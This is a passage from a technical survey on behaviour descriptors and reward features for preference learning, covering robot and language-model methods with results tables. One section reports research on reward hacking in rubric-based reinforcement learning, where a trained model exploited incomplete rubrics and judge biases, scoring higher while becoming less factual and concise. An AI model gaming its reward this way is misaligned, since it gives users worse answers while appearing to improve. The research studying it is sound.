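| 6 | 30 | 30 | −0.90 |
| 7 | 25 | 30 | −1 |

The reward model is a neural network that scores each moment. It learns from the choice of B over A in the usual way, but training also pushes its scores up in positive highlights and down in negative ones. The last moment of a highlight gets full weight, which is multiplied by a constant (here, 0.9) for each step back. From the choice alone, the network would learn only that B's total should be higher than A's, so it could also raise its scores for the moments when the cup tipped.

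The method is still crude. Moment 5 belongs to both highlights, so the two pushes on it nearly cancel. The network also learns that moments 3 and 4 were good, but not that distance was the reason. If the arm was high at the time, the network may partly attribute this to height.

In simulations of a running robot and a reaching arm, the method learned faster from 200 comparisons with explanations than the standard method did from 400 without them. But these tests did not use GPT-4. A program identified the relevant moments from the runner's forward speed or the arm's distance to its target, which are close to the true rewards for these tasks.

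The study with people used a simulated robot that had to reach a star by moving between three pedestrians. GPT-4 could choose from three features: distance to the goal, distance to a human and speed. Forty people answered 20 comparisons each, and half of them could also explain their choices. This half explained 61% of their choices, and the robot trained with their explanations reached a reward of just above 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the one trained on choices alone. Explaining only some choices therefore seems to help, but writing explanations takes extra time, which the number of comparisons doesn't include.

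### Guessing an unstated reason

People often leave out of their instructions what seems obvious to them. Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, use GPT-4 to fill these gaps. Their method, PLGA, first checks demonstrations for changes in behaviour that the person's instruction does not explain.

Suppose a user says "bring me the coffee" and guides the arm straight over a book. The next day a laptop is in the same place, and the user guides the arm around it. PLGA gives GPT-4 the list of objects in each scene, states that the user's path changed, and asks for possible preferences with confidence scores that add up to 1. The robot accepts the top answer if the entropy of the scores is below 1, and asks the user if it is above 1. It would accept "avoid electronics" if that scored 0.8 and two other explanations scored 0.1 each, but it would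 ask if the scores were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. GPT-4 then judges which kinds of object matter given the preference, and the software blanks out everything else in the camera image.

A preference stated in words has the advantage of applying to objects the robot has not yet encountered. For example, a real four-legged robot learned to avoid laptops from demonstrations of avoiding a drill.

Peng and colleagues also tested nine simulated scenarios in which an arm picked up, placed or swept objects, with 20 demonstrations for each. PLGA tended to beat a version that used only the instruction and another that learned from the whole image, but the difference was significant in only four scenarios. In a separate study, 12 people found that describing a preference took much less effort than editing a list of relevant objects. Robots trained with their descriptions also did significantly better than those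 trained on the instruction alone.

PLGA identifies relevant objects, but this isn't enough for a behaviour descriptor. It can find that the laptop matters without finding whether the user cares about the distance to it or the height above it. GPT-4 receives a description of the two scenes but not of how the path changed. Peng and colleagues suggest adding information about the motion so that the method can handle features such as the distance kept from an obstacle.

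*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* uses spoken or written corrections to revise the list of features in a linear reward, and demonstrations to learn their weights. This split seems sensible, because a person can easily say that tilt matters but would struggle to say that its weight is −0.5.

### Features written as code

In-context preference learning (*ICPL*; Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the language model write the features itself. The model gets a description of the task and the simulator's basic code, and writes six reward functions. Each is a short program that computes quantities such as forward speed and combines them into a score. A separate agent then trains on each reward function, and a person watches the six resulting videos and picks the best and the worst.

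The model receives the code behind both choices and records of how each component of the reward changed during training. It then writes six new reward functions. For a running task, early versions mostly rewarded progress, while later ones added terms for staying upright and moving smoothly.

After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners. That makes 11 choices in total, which Yu and colleagues count as 49 comparisons. The table shows results for five standard simulated tasks (higher is better, and the units differ between tasks). The second column gives the best result from three established preference-learning methods with 15,000 comparisons. "No feedback" means the language model wrote the same number of functions without information about which ones people preferred.

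| Task | Standard methods | No feedback | ICPL, program as judge | ICPL, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.23 | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 8.5 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Humanoid | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Shadow hand | 0.3 | 9.5 | 13.2 | 10.7 |
| Allegro hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 24.1 |

ICPL clearly beats the standard methods, but so does the language model without feedback. Most of ICPL's advantage on the two robot hands therefore comes from what the model can already write. The comparison with the standard methods also favours ICPL because each of its scores comes from the best of 150 trained agents, though Yu and colleagues report that its average scores are still better than theirs.

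Five volunteers acted as judges on these tasks. Their feedback improved the scores by 18.4% on average, but by only about 1% for the humanoid and the Allegro hand. More than half of the average comes from the quadcopter, where the improvement is much smaller than the variation between runs.

The benefit of feedback was clearer when the goal was hard to measure. Two other volunteers worked on getting a humanoid to jump like a person. The usual solution was to lift one leg and push off with the other. In the first round, one volunteer rejected this and chose a video in which the humanoid tried to jump with both legs but never left the ground. Later versions bent both legs and lowered the upper body before jumping. In an earlier version of the paper, *ICPL* (2024), 17 of 20 people preferred the resulting jump to the best one produced without feedback.

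These few choices take a long time to collect. Every round requires training new agents, so a participant waits several hours before giving more feedback.

### Letting people name the axes

Feature queries and lists of reasons restrict people to terms that researchers have chosen. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people compare two videos on any axis they can name, such as hygiene or speed. A single reward model takes a video and the name of an axis, and scores the video on that axis. It learns from each comparison through the Bradley-Terry model.

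The scores on the chosen axes form a behaviour descriptor whose components have readable names. The method keeps these scores separate rather than combining them into one reward. The robot's policy learns which actions go with which scores, and the user then asks for high or low values on each axis. This resembles adjusting the softness of a robot's step, but here the axes can come from the people giving feedback.

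Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, with 20 runs per method. One alternative imitated the original demonstrations and the robot's successful runs. Another learned from judgements of overall quality, with about as many labels as the new method (fewer for folding shorts).

| Task | Pairs compared | Imitation | Overall preference | Named axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
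| Putting toast on a plate | 295 | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Setting a table | 325 | 65% | 77% | 94% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 250 | 29% | 19% | 81% |
| **Average** | | **37%** | **34%** | **75%** |

The cube task favours named axes, because the robot cannot infer from a judgement of overall quality which of three bowls the user wants this time. Without that task, the averages are 40%, 39% and 73%, so the advantage remains large.

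In the toast task, one run might touch the toast with the gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. People may find it hard to say which run was better overall, but they can easily say which was cleaner and which plated the toast better.

Keeping the axes separate also lets the robot combine them in new ways. In a simulated task, the demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on the left peg, but only slow placements on the right. The robot still learned to place the nut quickly on the right peg, and did so better than any of the alternatives.

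People had less freedom to choose the axes than the method's name suggests. Torne and colleagues write that they fixed the axes in advance for every real task except the toast, although another passage describes people writing their own axes for the shorts. For the toast, people used 41 different labels, which a person or a program that merges synonyms has to reduce to the five axes the policy used: speed, smoothness, hygiene, plating quality and damage to the toast. The paper does not give the number of annotators, so it is unclear how much different people would agree on the axes.

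### Turning a sentence into a direction

Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, use comments on a single motion, such as "move farther from the stove". A team mostly at the University of Southern California trained one network to turn motions into vectors φ and adapted a language model to turn sentences into vectors ψ of the same length. If a sentence describes how motion B differs from motion A, training minimises

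−log σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A)))

where σ is the logistic function. The sentence therefore becomes a direction in the space of descriptors. As with similarity queries, this stage doesn't depend on what anybody prefers, since "B is farther from the stove" is true whether or not that is good.

When a user watches a motion and types "move farther from the stove", the algorithm adds ψ to the motion's descriptor. The result describes an imaginary, improved motion, and the algorithm records that the user prefers it to the original. The algorithm also records that the user prefers this imaginary motion to those that other remarks would have produced, on the assumption that people mention the most important improvement.

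Ten people tested this on a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 comments and, separately, 20 preference comparisons. The comments led to significantly better ratings of the learned behaviour over the session, and survey scores were 23.9% higher on average. Commenting also took 11.3% less time than comparing, even with typing, because people watched only one motion. But more participants found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

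### A word is not yet a measurement

A robot can use the descriptor "the cup is tilting" only if it can measure or recognise the tilt. ICPL's reward functions can read exact positions and speeds from the simulator, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate them from sensors. The language model can write a temperature feature for someone worried about spilling hot coffee, but an ordinary camera can't measure temperature.

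Most of PLGA's failures on the real robot occurred because the vision software found an object but could not describe it properly. In the simulated scenarios, the researchers had supplied correct outlines and labels for every object.

With learning from video, nobody has to write a formula for "hygiene", but people have to provide examples of it. Torne and colleagues' reward model also reduces each camera image to 128 by 128 pixels and skips most of the frames. That may be enough to recognise a gripper touching toast, but the model could easily miss a slight tilt of a cup.

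Hirota and colleagues still needed designed features to produce their training sentences. For the spoon task, these were speed, distance to the pan and success at picking up the spoon. A language model rephrased sentences about these features, bringing the total to 496. The method can therefore handle different ways of saying "slow down", but may fail on a remark about something outside the training data. They acknowledge this limit for new objects and for vague remarks such as "Be careful around that stove."

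### Plausible features that are wrong

Language models are good at suggesting what people typically want, which can differ from what a particular person wants. In the PREDILECT study, 11.5% of the time, GPT-4 reported features that a human labeller did not find in the person's remark. Holk and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompt also described the robot's general goal. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but reading a remark more accurately can't reveal a preference that the person never expressed.

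PLGA's confidence test offers limited protection. Suppose the user moved the arm around the laptop because its open screen blocked their view of the cup. If GPT-4 assigns high confidence to protecting electronics as the reason, the robot won't ask the user. The method is most likely to fail people with unusual reasons, because those reasons get low scores.

A feature can also be relevant but have the wrong formula. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward that a language model wrote for a simulated walker. It penalised walking faster than 1 m/s and standing taller than 1.2 m, though neither was a mistake in the task. Early in training, when the walker barely moved, the only useful signal came from two posture terms that encouraged it to stand still. The paper's method learns a correction from preferences and adds it to the written reward, but here the correction first had to undo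 part of that reward.

Learning the weights from a person's answers can remove a feature they do not care about. But if a feature measures how far the speed is from 1 m/s, no weight can turn it into "the faster, the better". People therefore need to be able to correct a feature's formula as well as its weight. ICPL allows this because the model can rewrite the code after each round.

A language model's suggestions about relevance can help even when some are wrong. Hwang and colleagues have a language model infer from an instruction which parts of the state are irrelevant, then train the reward to ignore them. In simulation, this matched or beat a method that received the same instruction without the list of irrelevant parts, although the model's lists sometimes contained mistakes. The simulated people cared only about features the researchers had listed, so the test does not cover preferences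 based on anything else.

### Has the model seen the task before?

The ant, the humanoid and the robot hands are standard benchmarks with human-designed rewards. Yu and colleagues kept the code for these rewards out of the prompts, but GPT-4's training data may have included it. If so, GPT-4's success on these benchmarks would be weak evidence that it can find good features for a new task.

Yu and colleagues argue that the model was not simply reproducing a memorised solution, because it did worse without feedback. Feedback therefore helped, but the scores without it were already high, and memory could explain part of them. A more direct test would be to change the variable names and reverse part of the goal, for example by asking the ant to run slowly with its body close to the ground. A model that relied on memory would tend to keep rewarding speed.

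The jumping task is better evidence because the researchers created it for the study and had no reward function for it. The language model produced the one-legged jump on its own, and a person had to reject it before the reward began to favour using both legs.

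## What serves as a descriptor when the behaviour is text?

A simulator provides the height and speed of a robot's arm, so a feature for the arm often takes only a few lines of code. Text has fewer properties that are this easy to measure. It is easy to write a program that counts the words in an answer, but hard to write one that checks whether the answer is polite or true. Developers therefore usually train the reward model to learn its own features, and the descriptor is the long vector that enters the model's last layer.

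A sparse autoencoder can make that vector readable. It is a network that rewrites a vector as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) puts one inside a reward model. One feature responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical matters such as privacy. But the list is too long for people to label (the ethics feature is number 60,427), so GPT-4o writes the labels.

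Researchers have looked for shorter descriptors by naming the important qualities in advance, by inferring them from people's past choices, and by learning a few hidden features that many people share.

### Scoring named qualities

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues wrote down 13 qualities, including factuality, readability and bias, and prompted a language model to score each answer on each quality (*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, 2023). They added the answer's length as a 14th feature, rescaled every feature to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and fitted the weights to human comparisons. This is the linear reward and Bradley-Terry model from the coffee example, with a language model scoring the 13 qualities.

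In one of their examples, somebody asks about the history of the Mona Lisa. One answer correctly attributes the painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and the other attributes it to somebody else in the late 18th century. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores on the three features with the largest weights.

| Feature | Weight | Correct answer | False answer | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.91 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
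| Enough detail | 0.235 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0 |
| Factuality | 0.187 | 1.69 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

These three features alone give the correct answer a 63% chance of winning. The table also shows that GPT-3.5 mistakenly rated the false answer as more factual than the average, which is 0.

Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an AI assistant) and SHP (questions and replies from online forums). To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers, then had Claude 2 compare that pick with one chosen at random from the same 16.

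| Reward model | Wins, HH-RLHF | Wins, SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Named features, scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Named features, scored by Flan-T5 | 74% | 58% |
| Ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 | 59% | 56% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows because they use the same underlying network. Named features had a clear advantage on HH-RLHF but almost none on SHP. They also made the reward model more stable. Two models that used named features and were fitted to separate sets of comparisons agreed closely once each set had more than 500 comparisons, whereas ordinary reward models agreed poorly, especially with little data.

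The helpfulness feature is a little suspect, though, because both datasets record which answer people found more helpful. Using a language model to score helpfulness is close to using it to predict which answer people preferred. The descriptor is short partly because one of its numbers relies on what GPT-3.5 has already learned.

### A separate list for every question

Unlike the 13 qualities, which are the same for every question, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is a special case of rubric grading, with a single criterion. Developers can therefore use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to questions without a checkable answer, a use that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys.

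A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion k, and records gₖ = 1 if it does and gₖ = 0 if it doesn't. In the version used by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, desirable properties have positive weights, undesirable ones have negative weights, and the reward is

R = (Σ wₖgₖ over positive weights + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) over negative weights) / Σ |wₖ|

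The judge's marks form a descriptor, but the weights come with the rubric instead of being fitted to somebody's choices.

Suppose a question about a painkiller has three criteria: the answer names the main risk (+5), gives the maximum dose (+3) and contains a false claim (−2). An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.8. If the rubric's author forgot the third criterion, the same answer would score 8 / 8 = 1, and further false claims would not lower its score.

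Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI found that real rubrics are lopsided in this way. In the 12,956 criteria they classified, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or false.

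They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions with such rubrics. Three frontier models compared its answers with those it gave before training. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

| Quality (seven-point scale) | Change after training |
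|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This closely resembles the recommendation system that gained revenue at the expense of whatever its proxy omitted. It doesn't prove that omitted criteria caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding negative criteria would prevent it, and they trained only one model in each condition. The judges of overall quality were also language models. The researchers had checked these judges against human experts on individual criteria, but experts might still disagree with their overall verdicts.

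A weak judge adds its own errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. Often, the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore removes many undeserved marks, but it cannot make up for missing criteria.

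The same limit applies to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubric before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how models exploit the judge by giving the judge known biases and observing when the exploitation starts.

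### Recovering the qualities from past choices

A list of qualities can include only those somebody has thought of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts from the comparisons instead, and searches for a "constitution" of at most n plain-language principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible.

Their algorithm shows a language model each pair of answers and the person's choice, and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, the model then states which answer each remaining principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant. If we code these results as +1, −1 and 0, each principle acts as a feature that measures the difference between two answers.

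The algorithm keeps the principles with the highest scores, counted as correct votes minus incorrect votes. It also discards any principle that is relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. With 65 pairs, it discards a principle that applies to only five of them, even if that principle is right every time. It could therefore lose a person's strong but rarely relevant preference.

Findeis and colleagues tested this on human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, using 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o with a constitution did about as well as GPT-4o with a simple instruction to pick the better answer. This is weak evidence for the constitution, because GPT-4o already agreed with most of the choices.

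A harder test reversed all the choices. GPT-4o then agreed with 66% of them with a constitution and 27% without one. With 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 61% and 34%. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same principles. The reversed test shows that a constitution can override a model's default preferences, but one blunt principle, such as preferring the less helpful answer, might produce much of this effect. Findeis and colleagues call their compression "lossy" and note that different constitutions can fit the same choices.

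A constitution also leaves the language model to decide what to do when principles conflict. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use explicit weights instead. They use a pretrained network to convert both answers in a pair into vectors, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how the feature affects people's choices, controlling for answer length.

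Here are some of the features they found in five datasets.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
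| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may be trained on contradictory preferences about refusals and tone. Readable features make these contradictions visible. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find and relabel harmful examples in LMArena, which improved a standard measure of safety by 37% without reducing overall performance.

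Across seven datasets, the 32 features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model not limited to those features. AUC measures how well a model separates the two possible outcomes, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On average, the 32 features kept 67% of the unrestricted model's improvement over guessing. They also kept 84% of the improvement available from the pretrained vectors, so more of the loss seems to come from using those vectors than from compressing them to 32 features.

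The vectors probably do not record whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively right answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. The autoencoder also cannot find a quality, such as politeness, if the two answers in a pair never differ in it.

The researchers checked the features against the reasons annotators had written for their choices. In 60.4% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the four or so active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. The features therefore capture part of what people think they respond to, though people's explanations may themselves be wrong.

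### Shared features and personal weights

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a single reward model has to be wrong about nearly half of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each person their own weights on shared features, as in the coffee example, but the algorithm also has to learn the features. It can learn them because people's preferences are related. Suppose four people compare the same four pairs of answers often enough for us to estimate how strongly each person prefers the first answer in each pair. The table shows these strengths as differences in score, so 2 means that the person picks the first answer 88% of the time and −2 means 12%.

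| Person | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 | −2.2 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Carla | 0.8 | −1.2 | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Dan | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 1.8 |

A rank-two approximation gives every person two weights and every pair two feature differences, and predicts each entry by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the products. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, finds the closest approximation:

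| Person (weights) | Pair 1 (1, 0) | Pair 2 (0, 1) | Pair 3 (2, −1) | Pair 4 (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Ben (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Carla (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Dan (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

For example, Ben's approximated entry for pair 4 is 1 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = 3. Every approximated entry is within 0.2 of the original, and the approximation accounts for 99% of the table's sum of squares. With one number for each person and pair, the best approximation would account for 77%. Using two numbers for each doesn't make a table this small any smaller, since 16 numbers replace 16. But for 1,000 people and 1,000 pairs, 4,000 numbers would replace a million.

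Suppose the two features are brevity and warmth, and a fifth person, Eva, chooses consistently. She picks the first answer in pairs 1 and 2, so both of her weights are positive. She picks the second answer in pair 3, so her weight on warmth must be more than twice her weight on brevity. These three choices narrow the possible directions of her weights from 360° to 27°. They also imply that she must prefer the first answer in pair 4, so there is no need to ask her about it.

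People make mistakes, so we need more answers from them. By the counting estimate we used for robots, two features need about four answers if all are correct, or about 27 if 27% are wrong. Each additional feature adds about another four answers in the first case and 27 in the second.

As with similarity queries, the learned features have no names and may be mixtures, such as the sum and the difference of brevity and warmth. Ben's weights would then be 1.5 and −0.5, but the predictions would not change. The table also covers only answers that people have already compared, so the algorithm needs a neural network to compute φ for new ones.

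In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) start from a singular value decomposition, then adjust the network and each person's weights together to make people's recorded choices more probable. For a new person, they freeze the network and fit only that person's weights. *LoRe* (2025) describes much the same architecture and also reports better predictions for new people.

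### How few answers are enough?

Barreto and colleagues tested their version on UltraFeedback, a dataset with 60,829 training examples. They replaced its preferences with those of simulated people who liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. The learner saw only the text and the choices, from which it learned 32 features. After ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated people, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices.

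The researchers also took an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between people, and refitted its last layer to each person's ten answers. The refitted models did no better than the original. A last layer trained on average preferences can therefore make a poor descriptor for individuals, because training does little to preserve the features on which people disagree.

They also prove a result about whom to ask. If m people each give n comparisons, and m is large, the gap between a fixed model's average error on these data and on the whole population is, with high probability, at most about

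√(2g(a/n + b) / m)

Here a is how much the error varies within one person's comparisons, b is how much the average error varies between people, and g depends on the required confidence. More answers per person reduce only the first term. If a and b are equal, 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people give a bound less than half as large as 1,000 comparisons from 100 people. For a fixed total, the bound is lowest with one answer per person, but one answer can't show how a person's preferences relate to each other, so learning the shared features requires several answers from at least some people.

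Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to simulate 84 users with different combinations of tastes, such as a liking for short or formal answers. The simulated users preferred personalised answers to the original model's 77% of the time after five comparisons from a new user, 83% after ten and 85% after 20. Training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as much data to reach the same performance. In a second dataset, based on PRISM, using more than six features brought little further improvement.

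The researchers also tested answers that followed the PRISM users' own written instructions to the language model. These won 61.9% of comparisons, against 76.7% for answers personalised from five choices. This supports the idea that choices can reveal preferences people do not put into words, although a language model again judged the comparisons.

In their study with real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons for training and 15 for testing. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came from the simulated users, so they transferred to real people at least to some extent. But the personalised answers were revisions of the originals, and some revisions might have pleased everybody. Comparing each person's answers with answers tailored to somebody else would separate the effect of personalisation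 from that of general improvement.

Learning shared features this way requires several people to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide. PRISM has 1,500 participants but no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgements from language models. Ten answers can also leave a person's weights very uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing each person to a single set of weights without recording this uncertainty.

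Readable features also make it easier to choose what to personalise. Movva and colleagues fit personal weights only to selected features, so a user can get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also being told only what they already believe.

### Collecting varied texts

A search for many different texts needs a descriptor too. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model to measure the quality of each text and the properties that determine its cell in the archive. For short stories, these properties could be the genre and whether the ending is happy. Nobody has to write a formula for a happy ending, but the variety of the archive depends on the accuracy of the model's judgements. If the model rates two stories differently when readers see no difference between them, the archive may keep both in separate cells.

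The researchers therefore asked people to rate the texts and to say which category each belonged to. They added up the average rating in every category that people recognised, so the total is low if readers do not find the variety that the model measured. People's quality ratings correlated with the model's.

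## Can one method produce good descriptors across tasks?

Most descriptors covered so far serve one task or a few similar ones. Features for carrying coffee are little help with folding towels, and somebody has to design, teach or learn each new set. A method that worked for any task would remove most of this effort.

### Why no short descriptor suits everyone

A reward model must give the same score to two behaviours that share a descriptor, so it can't represent a person who scores one of them 1 and everything else 0. Any descriptor that merges behaviours therefore fails for some possible preference.

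A single descriptor fails for nearly all possible preferences. Suppose people either accept or reject each of 100 motions, which allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of answers. If a descriptor sorts the motions into 50 groups, a reward model based on it must give every motion in a group the same answer. The model can therefore represent only 2⁵⁰ patterns, fewer than one in a million billion of the total.

A short descriptor can distinguish every behaviour if behaviour varies in only a few ways, as in mini-golf, but a robot in a kitchen can vary its behaviour in many more. In the mini-golf experiment by Bıyık and colleagues, the speed and angle of the shot determined where the ball went, so a flexible reward on these two numbers could in principle express any of the 40,320 rankings of the eight targets.

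Another way to avoid merging behaviours is to give each one its own serial number. This loses no information, but it is useless for learning, because a learner that knows a person likes motion 17 can't infer anything about motion 18. To generalise from a few answers, a learner has to assume that some behaviours deserve similar scores, and it will be wrong about people who would score those behaviours differently.

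Most of those 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are arbitrary preferences that hardly anyone has. Somebody who dislikes spilled coffee, for example, probably dislikes spilled soup too. A general method has to rely on regularities like this, so it will work only where they hold.

Language models may have picked up many of these regularities from human writing. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to help decide what an agent should practise in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 tasks they considered interesting with 90 dull variations, such as collecting a different number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. GPT-3 predicted which tasks people would find interesting, and the program cut the sampling weight of the boring ones to a thousandth. This worked better than practising tasks at random or concentrating on those where the agent's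 success rate was changing. However, the researchers had decided what counted as interesting, and few people would disagree that collecting a different number of pieces of wood is dull. The experiment also did not try to predict any individual's preferences.

### Three different goals

People who want a method that works "across tasks" may have any of these goals in mind:

- **One descriptor for many tasks.** Researchers build φ once and use it unchanged on tasks it has never been used for.
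- **One procedure for many tasks.** Each task gets its own φ, but the same procedure produces all of them.
- **One descriptor for many people.** The task stays the same, and φ has to keep whatever any of its users cares about.

Evidence for one of these goals can be irrelevant to another. A descriptor that suits a thousand people on one task may be useless on the next. The impossibility argument is strongest against the goal of one descriptor for many tasks, because φ must be fixed before the new task is known. A procedure for producing descriptors can at least use information from the task, or from someone asked about it, to determine what to leave out.

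### One descriptor for many mazes

Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen (2016), in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, learned a descriptor on some mazes and used it on others. Their simulated robot had six sensors for walls and four for the direction of the goal, and it could turn left, turn right or move forward. For each combination of sensor readings, the basic descriptor recorded how often the robot took each action. This gives at most 2¹⁰ × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which mean the same thing in every maze.

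To find out which numbers mattered, they ran novelty search on training mazes and kept the first behaviour and the successful behaviour from each run that reached the goal. Their better method gives feature k the weight

wₖ = average of |sₖ − īₖ|ᵖ

where sₖ is the feature's value in a successful behaviour, īₖ is its average in the first behaviours, and p controls how strongly the method favours the biggest changes. Suppose one feature rises from 0.3 to 0.8 in every successful run and another from 0.3 to 0.55. With p = 1, the first gets twice the weight of the second. With p = 8, the value in the experiments, it gets 256 times the weight.

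Most of the highest-ranked features described moves that a greedy robot would avoid, such as turning away from the goal to get around a wall. Meyerson and colleagues tested the weighted descriptor on 5,000 new mazes of each of six types. Searches that used it solved more mazes than searches that used the hand-designed descriptor (the robot's final position), the unweighted numbers or a record of the robot's actions. They also solved more than a direct search for the goal.

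The largest gains came in mazes surrounded by trees, for which the robot had six extra sensors. Training in closed mazes, where the robot never met a tree, worked better than training in open ones. The method assumes that the robot is equally likely to take any action in a situation it has not met. The tree features therefore had the same values in the first and the successful behaviours, and got a weight of zero.

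A descriptor that ignores trees is ideal if trees are only a distraction, but it loses relevant information if someone minds the robot bumping into them. The experiment didn't test that case, because success meant reaching the goal and nobody expressed a preference. It shows that a descriptor can transfer between tasks that share sensors, actions and a definition of success.

### One reward model for many robots

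Recent work on robots aims for much wider transfer. Researchers start with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and has already been trained on large amounts of both. They train it further on robot videos to score how well the robot in a video carries out a given instruction. The hidden vector from which the model calculates this score serves as a descriptor, as the last layer of any reward model does.

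In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 45,072 examples to score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Existing datasets contain mostly successes, so the team created failures by cutting videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot". Training the smaller model without these artificial failures raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

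They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose task descriptions did not appear in training. Their larger model had the smallest average error, 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. But accuracy varied a lot between robots and scenes: the larger model's error was 1.39 on one two-armed robot, and GPT-5's ranged from 0.28 to 1.37. The general-purpose models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

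Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks in settings that were new to the reward model. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (robot before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |
| Larger *RoboReward* model | 50% | 80% |
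| A person | 75% | 90% |

The learned reward produced 64% of the improvement that a person's reward produced on the first task, and 88% on the second. These percentages are very uncertain because there were so few trials.

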